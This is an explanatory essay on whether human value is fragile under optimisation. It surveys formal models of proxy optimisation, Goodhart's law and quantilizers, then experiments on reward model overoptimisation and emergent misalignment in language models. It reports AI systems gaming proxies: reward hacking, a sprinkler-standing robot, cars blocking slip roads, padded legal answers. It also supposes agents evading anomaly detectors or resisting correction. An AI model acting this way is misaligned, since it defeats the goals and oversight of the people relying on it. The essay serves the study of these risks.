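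Their example is software that recommends posts to users. The four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. The worth of a state is the sum of these attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. With every floor set at zero, the best state has each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. A company that optimises only revenue and engagement will raise both to √50, or about 7.07, and leave the other two at zero. The total is then about 14.1, or 71% of the best.

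Whether the company has made things worse depends on the attributes' starting values. Users are worse off if all four attributes started at 4, for a total of 16, but better off if they all started at 3, for a total of 12. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start with posts in random or date order, which gives plenty of diversity and wellbeing. The total eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

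With this resource limit and zero floors, an agent that optimises J of L attributes achieves √(J/L) of the best possible total. Omitting one attribute out of four leaves 87%, and omitting one out of a hundred leaves 99.5%. If total value is the sum of the attributes, one attribute can therefore fall to its floor without reducing the total much.

### How far there is to fall

The amount of novelty in a world cannot fall below zero, whereas wellbeing can be negative, since people can be in agony. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about attributes that can fall very far.

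The theorem requires a condition they call compactness. Leaving the floors aside, the set of states that respect the resource limit and are worth at least u must be closed and bounded for every amount u. This means that if you keep changing the world in any one direction, it eventually becomes either impossible or worth less than u. They prove that the condition holds exactly when, for any u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute missing from it, there is some floor low enough that optimising the proxy brings the worth of the world down to u or less, so there is no limit to the damage if the floors can be set low enough.

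The sum of squares can't illustrate this, because squares grow again below zero. Pushing diversity down to −10 would use up resources instead of freeing them. An example from the philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works better. There are two goods, say happiness x and beauty y. The worth of the world is x + y, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

In the best state, happiness and beauty are both 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If descendants care only about happiness and the floor for beauty is zero, they push happiness up to 4.25, and the total is also 4.25, or 64% of the best. If the floor is −10, they reduce beauty to −10, but happiness rises to just 4.32 because nearly all the resources were already going into it. The total is then −5.68. With a floor of −100, the total is about −96. In both of these cases, the descendants do enormous damage by our standards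 and gain less than a tenth of a unit of happiness compared with a floor of zero.

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. It holds in this example, yet if the world starts with both goods at 2 and the floors are at zero, optimising happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25. This does no harm because the floor stops the descendants before the total falls below its starting value. Compactness also fails for anyone who thinks there is a limit to how bad things can get, although such people have just as much reason to worry about proxies. If we rescale x + y to a score between 0 and 1, the descendants still end up in the same corner.

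Neth suggests another condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some missing attribute is above its floor today and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. The theorem about floors then implies that optimisation will leave us worse off than we are now. In the happiness example, the condition holds if both goods start at 3, since the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but not if both start at 2.

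This condition is much more natural, and almost everyone would accept it for conscious experience. But it assumes most of the conclusion. To find out whether an attribute meets it, we have to ask how bad the world would be without that attribute, which is the question Yudkowsky raised with his thought experiments. The mathematics adds a reason to expect the attribute to disappear completely instead of becoming rarer. Even so, a world could be worse than today's and still be far from worthless.

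The model also assumes that an agent can lower each attribute separately, which may be false of consciousness if discoveries depend on it. Neth points out that the theorems describe only where the process ends, not how long it takes. Descendants might need a million years to reach the floor.

### Changing the proxy along the way

An incomplete proxy does much less harm if somebody can replace it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value it adds per extra unit of resources. In the example with squares, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s), so an extra unit of resources adds the most value when it goes to the scarcest attribute.

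Suppose revenue and engagement are at 7, and diversity and wellbeing are at 1. Their squares add up to 100 and their total is 16. The designers can name only two attributes at a time, but they can change which two, and the software leaves the others alone. They first name revenue and diversity, which together use 50 units of resources. The software moves both to 5, and the total rises to 18. The designers then name engagement and wellbeing, the software moves those to 5, and the total reaches 20. Each proxy omitted half of what people care about, but using one after the other led to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that pairing the most and least sensitive attributes in this way always leads to the best state, provided that the curves for worth and resource use are suitably smooth.

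The hard part is getting the software to leave the other attributes alone. If it may do anything to them, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because it could destroy any amount of wellbeing for a trivial gain in revenue. In a middle case, where the software never wastes resources, optimising the most sensitive attributes helps for a short distance, and the designers have to step in before it goes further. Neth objects that all this requires people to measure every attribute and know how much it matters, and that people who could do so would hardly need a proxy.

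Yudkowsky also worries that if descendants' values drift, nobody will be left who wants the correction. However, an influential minority that still cared about diversity could complain when diversity became scarce.

### The right list with the wrong weights

Grace expects minds that learn values from people to keep all of those values but get the proportions slightly wrong. Neth acknowledges that the omission models don't cover this case, but a model by Cross and colleagues does. Its agents want more of every attribute that humans want more of, and differ from humans only in how much of one attribute they would give up for another.

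Such an agent always ends up on the frontier, the set of states where you can't raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind could reduce the world's value to a given level if and only if some state on the frontier is worth that little to us. In their example, a restaurant aims to serve many meals and satisfy its customers. A standard can rise with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction and still lead the restaurant to serve as many dreadful meals as it can.

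They also mention humans who value 2a + b and an agent that values a + 2b, and say the result depends on the shape of the set of options. If a and b can't fall below zero, we can calculate the following results for three shapes.

| Options | Descendants choose | Worth to humans | Best for humans | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square: a and b each at most 1 | a = 1, b = 1 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Quarter-disc: a² + b² ≤ 1 | a = 0.45, b = 0.89 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 80% |
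| Straight budget line: a + b ≤ 1 | a = 0, b = 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

In the square, the two goods don't compete, so everybody wants the same corner. On the quarter-disc, each good gets harder to produce as you make more of it, which encourages descendants to make some of both. On the straight line, the difficulty stays constant, and they put everything into b.

On the straight line, descendants who value 1.01a + b choose what we would have chosen, while descendants who value a + 1.01b lose half the value, even though the two groups have almost identical values. On the quarter-disc, both would keep about 95%. Grace's optimism about slight errors is therefore safer if the set of options is curved. That depends partly on physics. A civilisation that can devote each galaxy to either good, with no loss of efficiency, faces something close to a straight line.

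Curvature in the values can limit the loss just as curvature in the options can. Suppose a and b still share a linear budget, but humans judge the world by the cube root of a²b and descendants by the cube root of ab². Humans would divide the budget two to one in favour of a, and descendants two to one in favour of b. By human standards, the descendants' choice keeps 79% of the highest achievable value. When goods are multiplied together, losing one completely leaves no value at all, but getting the proportions wrong is fairly harmless.

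Cross and colleagues also show that everything can be lost and illustrate this with a rhombus. Here is a rhombus that works for the same two sets of values.

| Corner of the rhombus | Humans' score, 2a + b | Descendants' score, a + 2b |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 1 |
| a = 0.6, b = 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| a = 0.4, b = 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 1 | 2 |

Descendants choose the last corner, where humans score lower than anywhere else in the rhombus. This requires an unusual set of options in which nobody can throw both goods away, whereas in real life it is usually easy to have less of everything. Cross and colleagues accept that such shapes are "not terribly natural".

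The rhombus also shows that a "catastrophe" may be bad only relative to the other options. The descendants' choice is worth 1 to us, as it was on the straight budget line, but here we call it a total loss because no available option is worse. If every option in the rhombus is a wonderful world, the descendants still choose a wonderful world.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose a better measure, which compares the value of an outcome with two others. The baseline value is what we would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the orthogonal value is what we would get if events unfolded in a way unrelated to human preferences. If the baseline is 60, the orthogonal value is 0 and the agent delivers 30, it has undone half of what past human effort and good luck had achieved. A robot that knocks over a vase does only slightly worse than the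 baseline, so the outcome isn't catastrophic. This measure is well suited to the debate about fragility because it distinguishes Yudkowsky's dull universe, which has roughly the orthogonal value, from a future that falls short of the best but may still be far above the baseline.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, but a more familiar example is a school that teaches to the test. Test scores and knowledge rise together at first, but eventually the easiest way to raise scores further is to drop everything that isn't on the test, or to cheat.

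With a straight budget line, descendants who pursue their own values first raise the worth of the world to us, then lower it. Suppose they start with a and b both at 0.2, which is worth 0.6 to us. They use their spare resources to raise both goods, with b rising twice as fast because they value it twice as much. When they reach the budget line, a is 0.4 and b is 0.6, and the world is worth 1.4 to us. From there they can gain only by swapping a for b. They do so until a is zero, and the world's worth to us falls from 1.4 to 1.

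*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same geometry applies to machines that learn by maximising a reward. Each way such a machine could behave corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving towards the proxy from the middle of the solid always increases the true reward at first. When the machine reaches a wall, it has to turn, and any turn might start to reduce the true reward. The risk is greater when the angle between the two rewards is wide.

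To measure how often this happens, they generated many small artificial worlds, including decision trees and grids with up to 14 squares on each side, and gave each one a random true reward. They made the proxies by mixing more and more of a second random reward into the true one. As they increased the pressure to maximise the proxy, the true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

This is some of the only evidence in the mathematical literature about how common the problem is, but it is hard to apply to descendants. The 19.3% figure counts drops of any size, so the loss in some of those cases may have been very small. It also includes proxies that had almost nothing in common with the true reward, so it doesn't measure how often slightly wrong values do harm. In the other 80.7% of cases, the true reward never fell, but it may have stayed low throughout, so they can't all be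 counted as successes.

### A single wrong score

Cross and colleagues have two more models, in which an agent's values are the scores it gives to whole worlds. They use these models to ask how strict a test would have to be to exclude every agent that would choose the worst world.

One of the models has a finite number of possible worlds. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, which can be set in four ways. Humans give a score of 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn, because then they crash. An agent that agrees with the first three scores but gives the crash a 1 is right about three quarters of the worlds, but it will crash the trains because it scores that outcome highest.

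It does so more reliably the harder it optimises. Cross and colleagues describe an optimiser that starts with an equal chance for each world, multiplies each chance by e^(k × score), and rescales the chances to add up to one. Here k measures the optimiser's power. At k = 0 it picks at random, and the average result is worth 0.5 to us. At k = 10 the average is about 0.26, and at k = 50 it is below 0.01.

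One proof shows that if humans consider no world perfect, any test that lets through an agent that scores even one world wrongly also lets through a ruinous agent. If humans consider some worlds perfect, the test can be slightly looser and still keep out ruinous agents. To be ruinous, an agent must then score every perfect world wrongly as well as one bad world, because otherwise it might choose a perfect one.

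The other model has a continuous range of worlds, and its test allows an agent's scores to differ slightly from human scores everywhere, but greatly only in rare cases. No test of this kind is strict enough to exclude a ruinous agent. One can construct such an agent by taking the human scores, adding a thin spike at the worst world that rises to a perfect score, and slightly lowering the scores of the best worlds so that the tip of the spike is the highest point. The lowered scores stay within the permitted disagreement, and the spike can be made thin enough to meet any limit on large disagreements.

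Suppose each world is a number between 0 and 1, its worth is that number, and the spike covers the numbers from 0 to 0.001. Someone who checked the agent's ratings of 1,000 random worlds would have a 63% chance of including at least one from the spike. If the spike covered only a millionth of the range, the chance would be 0.1%.

One could rule out thin spikes by assuming that a score can't climb faster than some fixed rate, so a tall spike needs a wide base. This helps a lot when worlds differ in only one respect, but when they differ in many, even a wide spike is hard to find. A region that spans a tenth of the range in each of ten respects makes up only one ten-billionth of the whole.

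### From possible to likely

Cross and colleagues admit that the agent with the spike isn't natural. They say that working out how likely ruinous proxies are would require an assumption about how agents get their values. We can try some simple assumptions.

In a variant of the train example, one of the agent's four scores is wrong. The error is equally likely to affect any of them, and the wrong score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent crashes the trains only if the error affects the crash's score (a one in four chance) and the new score is above 0.9 (a one in ten chance). So an error can cause a crash, but the chance is one in 40.

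Now suppose there are a billion worlds, the best is still worth 0.9, and the agent scores a few of them at random. With one random score, there is a 10% chance that a wrongly scored world outscores the best one. With ten the chance is 65%, and with 50 it is 99.5%. An agent with only 50 wrong scores in a billion is therefore nearly certain to choose a world it is wrong about. On average, that world will be no better than one picked at random. If almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, the chosen world will probably be worthless too, which is Yudkowsky's conclusion.

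The calculation gives such a bad result because it assumes that errors are large and random. A learner that generalises from examples would probably make similar errors about similar worlds, and many of those errors would be small. If every error is small, the world the agent chooses can't be much worse than the best one available, however many there are.

The shape of the error distribution matters even when there is no upper limit to the size of the errors. Suppose the agent's score for each option is its true worth plus an error, and both follow the same bell curve. On average, the highest-scoring option's true worth is only half as far above average as its score, but longer searches still find better options. The option that scores highest out of 1,000 has an average true worth about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and this rises to about 3.4 for a search of a million.

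If instead a few options have enormous errors of widely varying size, a long enough search will pick the option with the biggest error. That option's true worth is about average, so the search achieves nothing by the true standard. This is the extreme form of Goodhart's law. Cross and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kwa and colleagues that examines when such "catastrophic Goodhart" is likely in AI systems that learn from human feedback.

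### How much an agent would have to know

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to show that disaster is the normal result, not just a possible one. They consider a very capable agent that judges its actions entirely by their outcomes, and ask how much information about human preferences its goal must contain for the result to be acceptable on average.

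An agent that knows nothing about the world or about us is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. A superintelligent agent with a random goal is much worse, because it will rearrange the world to suit that goal. Let v be the lowest average result we would accept, on a scale where 1 is the best. Let ε be roughly what we would get from the capable agent with a random goal, and let p be the chance that the agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which that chance is highest. Marklund and colleagues prove that the goal must contain at least D/p bits of information about our preferences, where

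D = v log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε)).

D is roughly what it takes to specify one good outcome. Most good outcomes turn out to be impossible, so the agent needs a long list of alternatives, and dividing by p accounts for this.

If v is one half and ε is one in a million, D is about 9 bits. If p is also one in a million, the goal needs 9 million bits, about the size of a photograph. If p is one in a trillion, it needs about a terabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for an agent that manages a company's software might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

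The proof assumes that the worth of one outcome gives no information about the worth of any other. This is a very strong assumption, and it rules out a mind learning from examples, which Grace is counting on. For example, someone who knows that people hate being burned can infer that they would hate being burned by a particular candle.

Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. The agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups, and p becomes the chance that it can reach the group. They doubt that this helps much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That seems right for narrow groups, such as two versions of the same software with different code comments, but wrong for broad ones. "Worlds in which everybody is free and healthy" includes a huge variety of futures, and a capable agent could probably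 reach some of them. If p is close to one, the requirement falls back to about 9 bits.

Perhaps the theorem's main use is to turn the disagreement into one about the structure of human values. People who think these values have a simple structure that a learner can pick up should expect the theorem's requirement to be modest, while those who think they are a long list of unrelated facts should expect it to be impossible to meet.

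### Optimising less

All these models give less alarming results if the agent optimizes less strongly. Karwowski and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop optimizing, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below the sine of that limit times the proxy's steepest possible gain.

With the straight budget line, the angle between the two sets of values has a sine of 0.6. While descendants are raising both goods, they gain 2.24 by their own standard for each unit of distance, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24, or 1.34. Sliding along the line gains them only 0.71 per unit, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops them when they reach the line. The world is then worth 1.4 to us. Without the rule, they would slide along the line until it was worth only 1.

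The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the artificial world. It loses this much because it has to guard against every possible true reward within the permitted angle, including many that would have kept rising. If we had shared the descendants' values, stopping at the line would have wasted a fifth of what was possible.

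Another way to limit optimisation is to pick at random from the top-ranked options, like the mind that chose from its 100 favourite futures. Jessica Taylor proposed a design of this kind, called a quantilizer, in 2016. If disastrous options make up a share p of everything it might do, and it picks from the top fraction q, its probability of choosing a disastrous one is at most p/q. In the world with a spike over its first thousandth, an agent that always chooses its favourite gets a result worth 0. A quantilizer that picks from its top 10% chooses an option in the spike at most 1% of the time, and its average result is worth about 0.94.

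Quantilizing helps much less when the agent's weights are wrong. With the straight budget line, an agent that values a + 2b and picks at random from the top tenth of all affordable combinations gets a result worth 1.07 to us on average, compared with 1 if it takes its favourite. Nearly all its top options neglect a, so choosing among them at random helps little. Quantilizers protect well against rare, large errors but poorly against a consistent bias.

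Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result that they call Goldilocks' law. However little information we can give an agent about our preferences, some goal and some level of optimisation will leave us better off than doing nothing. This assumes only that some of the harmless things the agent might do by default are better than others. The result is encouraging, but like the pessimistic results, it doesn't show how to find the right level of optimisation.

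Neth suggests watching whether things are getting better or worse, and stopping when they get worse. This takes less knowledge than the other methods but is still demanding, because the harm might show up only decades later or have some other cause. To descendants whose values have drifted, things will also keep looking better even as they become as bad as possible by the original values. These descendants would have a reason to hold back only if they suspected that their own values were wrong.

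Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, conclude that an agent that does have such doubts, and expects to learn the true goal later, should balance how well it does in the meantime against how many different goals it will still be able to achieve. Similarly, a restaurant owner who doesn't know what people will order should stock ingredients for many dishes before customers arrive.

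Suppose descendants are deciding whether to turn all of their material into a or b. Only one of these has any value, and they think each is equally likely to be the valuable one. If they commit now, they can expect half of the possible value. If waiting a year would reveal the answer but spoil a tenth of the material, they can expect 90% by waiting. If they will never find out, waiting only loses material, and they should go with their best guess. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent too fond of keeping its own options open might stop other people from correcting it.

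Turner has proved that this sort of caution can't guarantee an agent more than half of the value it could have achieved if it has no idea which goal is the true one. The simplest case is a choice between an apple and a banana when only one of them is worth having. Tossing a coin gives half the value on average whichever fruit is the right one, and no method of choosing does better in both cases. Descendants with slightly wrong values wouldn't be that ignorant, since most of what they cared about would still be a good guide to the true goal.

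## Experiments with learned approximations of human judgement

The small-scale tests of fragility come from AI development. Developers train one model to predict what people like, then use its predictions to choose or shape the output of another. The first model is a slightly wrong copy of human standards, and researchers can measure what happens as they optimize the second model's output more strongly to score well on the first. Much of the argument between Grace and her critics is therefore about machine learning.

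### The most cat-like image

A reader who replied to Grace proposed taking a program that has learned to recognise cats, finding the image it rates as most cat-like, and seeing whether that image looks like a cat to us. If it does, the utopia a machine rates as perfect might be pretty good too.

The obvious way to find the image that a program scores highest as a cat is to start with random pixels and keep changing them to raise the score. Researchers who use this method to study image networks usually get noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the network responds to very strongly, rather than a cat. The program may classify nearly every photograph correctly, but photographs are a tiny share of all possible images, and nothing restricts the search to them.

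Such failures turn up here even though nobody set out to fool the program, because the search selects only for a high score.

Grace's example of computer-generated faces differs from the pixel search because a generative model learns to produce images like the ones it was trained on, whereas the pixel search finds the image with the highest score. Descendants who wanted a future much like the good things they already knew would resemble the generative model. Yudkowsky is worried about descendants who would pursue the highest score, as the pixel search does.

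The search method also matters. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) describes a way to get natural-looking images out of a model that can only score them. It builds each image from layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and adjusts all the layers together. This produces a balance of coarse and fine detail much like that in real photographs. The scoring model therefore contained more information about how things look than the noise suggested. But the method works because its designers built general knowledge of natural images into the search, and nobody knows how to do the same for good futures.

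### How true quality rises and falls

Most of the later experiments use language models. A reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and learns to score each answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of how a useful score can go wrong, in which a language model gives one of three answers to a question.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
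|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In ordinary use the score is a good guide, because A beats B on both measures and C rarely comes up. When the model instead writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the average true quality rises from 0.74 for a single answer to 0.84 for the best of four. It then falls to 0.81 for the best of ten, 0.47 for the best of a hundred and 0.40 for the best of a thousand, where the model almost always picks C.

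*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in real language models. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers for a small model's score in one of two ways. They either generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, or used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more common.

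With both methods, the large model's score for the answers went up at first and later came down. For the best of n answers, the curve was close to

true score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how strongly the small model's errors pull it down. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. If the best of 10 answers were the peak, for example, the whole gain would be gone by about the best of 740. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000, where it still worked.

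This is the clearest evidence that pursuing a slightly wrong standard can undo the good it did at first. Zero on this scale is the quality of the language model's usual answers, so the evidence doesn't show that the result is worthless. Under the formula, the score falls without limit as d grows, but nobody has observed such a fall.

The pattern also appears when developers skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits those methods when the language model GPT-4 judges quality.

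Sometimes the decline starts almost immediately. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model was trained to answer legal questions, with 476 training steps planned. It answered 50% of a test set correctly after 15 steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. On a larger set of 320 questions, the full training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only four. Meanwhile, the answers grew longer and filled up with citations and legal jargon.

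Pursuing a wrong standard need not cause any decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so pursuing it does no harm. Pursuing other proxies can make results worse at first and better later. The effect depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds.

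### Larger judges and more examples

Gao and colleagues found that the damage shrank smoothly as reward models got larger. More data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. This is roughly what Grace would predict, since a closer copy of the standard gives a better result. If value were so fragile that any error was ruinous, improving a reward model would make little difference until it was perfect. A larger language model had less to gain from optimisation, but its true score peaked at about the same distance as a smaller one's.

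The improvement is slow, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters. They then had each one choose the best of up to 8,192 answers. Their theory gives a ceiling on the improvement in true quality:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

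Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is how far the choice may depart from ordinary answers, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Only the smaller of the two terms in the brackets affects the ceiling, so more data doesn't raise it when K is smaller, and searching harder doesn't raise it when the data term is smaller.

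On this theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises it by only about 40%. The results fit this rule very well, though a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. Achieving these gains also requires stopping at exactly the right moment. Aouad and colleagues could find that moment because they had the large model's scores, which someone with only the proxy would lack.

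A more accurate judge isn't always a better one to learn from. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied models that write stories. Their reference judge learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with the voters on 79% of the pairs in a separate test. Smaller judges learned from the reference judge and then trained the writers. Some reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered at once. The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size, but the ones that answered at once trained the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the reference judge's ratings.

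Raychev and colleagues also saved one of the judges at several points during its own training. A version that was 79.2% accurate trained a better writer than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. Wentworth's complaint about "distance" applies here, because the more accurate judge was closer to the reference on stories by people but apparently not on the stories the writer learned to produce. Larger judges did generally help, even when they were larger than the writer.

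The ranking of the two kinds of judge may depend on the evaluator. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the writer trained by the quick judge in 42, close to the 40 expected by chance.

In one setting, 94% of the stories from the writer's highest-rated stage began with the same line. The judges compared two stories at a time, both written for the same prompt, so they couldn't detect this repetition, which a reader of many stories would quickly notice. Grace expects a mind that learns from examples to get values slightly wrong, without dropping one altogether. Here a learned standard seems to have dropped something very close to boredom, because the judge was never given many stories at once.

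Larger reward models also appear to help with image generation. In *RewardDance* (2025), generators trained against larger reward models kept producing images with a wider spread of scores than those trained against smaller ones. The paper takes this as a sign that the generators were still exploring and had not settled on a trick for getting high scores.

### Staying near ordinary behaviour

People usually choose a proxy because it works in the situations they know. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a standard that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, and examines what happens when an agent departs from that pattern. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when humans drive. But when the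 self-driving cars maximised average speed, they blocked the slip roads, so traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while the cars trying to join waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried the same thing in four other settings. A simulated government set pandemic lockdown rules using a proxy that ignored some political downsides. A device gave diabetic patients insulin using a proxy that put too much weight on saving money. A language model answered questions, and a robot watered tomatoes but also earned reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered. The table gives the true score in each setting, where higher is better.

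| Task | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy alone | Proxy, staying near ordinary behaviour | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Answering questions | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Pursuing the proxy alone gave worse results than ordinary behaviour in every case, and far worse results in traffic and insulin. With a penalty for straying from ordinary behaviour, agents trained on the same proxies did better than ordinary behaviour. In traffic and insulin, the agent achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true goal, but in the pandemic it achieved only about 11%. The penalty kept the simulated government from doing worse than ordinary behaviour, but gave it no information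 about the costs that the proxy left out.

If the insulin device gives slightly less insulin than usual each time, it behaves almost normally at every step, yet the patient's blood sugar eventually moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise unusual situations as well as unusual actions. Values could drift in the same way if each generation departed only slightly from the customs of the one before.

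Limiting how far a model can move from its original behavior also has a drawback: the model can't improve much, even when the learned judge is mostly right. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original language model did no more good than stopping training early. In the story-writing experiment, loosening a similar limit improved the stories over the whole range tested, though not at every step. The peak rating was 357 under the tightest setting and 1,122 under the loosest.

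This kind of restraint also can't protect against some errors. Suppose a language model changes one in a million of its answers to one that the reward model overrates by a million points. Its average score rises by one point, although 99.9999% of its behaviour is unchanged and its answers are no better. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if enormous errors are common enough, a model can reach any average score this way while staying arbitrarily close to its original behaviour. If large errors are very rare and independent of true quality, loosening the restraint can raise true quality without limit.

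Kwa and colleagues looked for enormous errors in two publicly available reward models. The models' scores for tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, mostly followed something like a bell curve. They also searched for strings of text that would fool one of the reward models. If a language model used the best of these strings 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, but its behaviour would move a long way from the original. Choosing good answers would raise the score far more for the same change in behaviour. This is mildly reassuring, although a stronger search might find worse errors.

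Kwa and colleagues suspect that true quality fell in the earlier experiments, even though enormous errors are rare, because errors and quality are connected. The answers a reward model overrates most may tend to be bad ones. They also give an example of how moderate errors can do harm. In it, a judge is exactly right about excellent and terrible essays but erratic about middling ones. If the judge's errors are large enough, the highest marks go to middling essays that the judge misread, and a long search for the top mark ends with an average essay.

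### Correcting the judge along the way

Those who expect gradual change hope that people will notice mistakes and fix them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a similar process of correction. They trained a language model against a small reward model, collected comparisons of its new answers, retrained the reward model, and repeated this for four rounds. A larger model again replaced the human judges.

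The gap between the proxy and the true standard narrowed with each round. In the first round, true quality collapsed when the language model moved far from its starting point, but this did not happen in later rounds. Most methods improved little after the third round, and a small gap remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had predicted such diminishing returns. They expected the benefit to grow as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so that going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

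The best results came from keeping all the old comparisons and restarting from the original language model in every round. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the damage was hard to undo. After a second bad round, the model's average true score never got above zero again, although its judge kept improving. Mixing the old and new models worked better but didn't fix the worst cases.

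A civilisation can keep its old comparisons as books and records, but it can't restart from the original people. If this result carries over, how early the correction comes matters a great deal. The experiment is also easier than real life in one respect, because the standard used to correct the judge never drifted.

### Whether language models hold the values they describe

Some people think language models have already answered Yudkowsky's argument. If you describe two worlds to a good language model and ask which one people would find more beautiful, it will probably answer sensibly. On this view, developers now have an explicit approximation of human values that is easy to query and that they can use in training, something that seemed out of reach in 2009.

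The usual reply is that understanding a value is different from having it. A paperclip maximiser could know precisely what people care about and still make paperclips, just as a person can understand its goal without sharing it. Yudkowsky's claim is about the aims that shape the future, so a machine's knowledge of human values is evidence against it only if that knowledge guides what the machine does.

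Defenders of language models answer that developers could use the model's judgement as the goal itself, by having it score possible outcomes and training another system to pursue high scores. The goal would then include what the model understands about human values. But the trained system might learn to pursue something else that merely went with high scores in training. Even if it adopted the goal, it would be optimising a learned approximation of human judgement, which brings back the rising and falling curve. A powerful enough optimiser may find outcomes that the language model misjudges, and may also get past any system meant to detect unusual cases.

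An early, informal test of GPT-3 shows such a misjudgement. When someone who loved kicking kittens asked whether it was okay, the model answered no, because kittens feel pain. But when the model was told that kicking kittens was virtuous and that more was better, and was then asked whether to kick two or four, it answered that more was better. Newer models have far more knowledge, but the example shows that a model can represent a value correctly and still contradict it in its answer when the question is framed differently.

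How much this matters depends on how strong the search is. One participant in the debate described a race between how many steps ahead a system can plan and how difficult developers can make such mistakes to find. This seems a better framing than asking whether the models "understand" us.

Language models are relevant to the complexity of value. One commenter estimates that GPT-4 is about a thousand times the size of the human genome. If the basis of human values fits in the genome, as Yudkowsky's evolutionary account suggests, it is unsurprising that a much larger file can represent them. However, this comparison is little evidence about whether value is fragile.

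### Whether a small change stays small

Grace seems to assume that small errors in values stay roughly separate, so that a mind that cares too little about justice would still care properly about friendship. Experiments on language models suggest that values can change together. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained only to write insecure code, without warning its users, also began to give malicious advice and praise tyrants in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The broad change did not occur when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the model seems to have learned from what the behaviour implied about its character.

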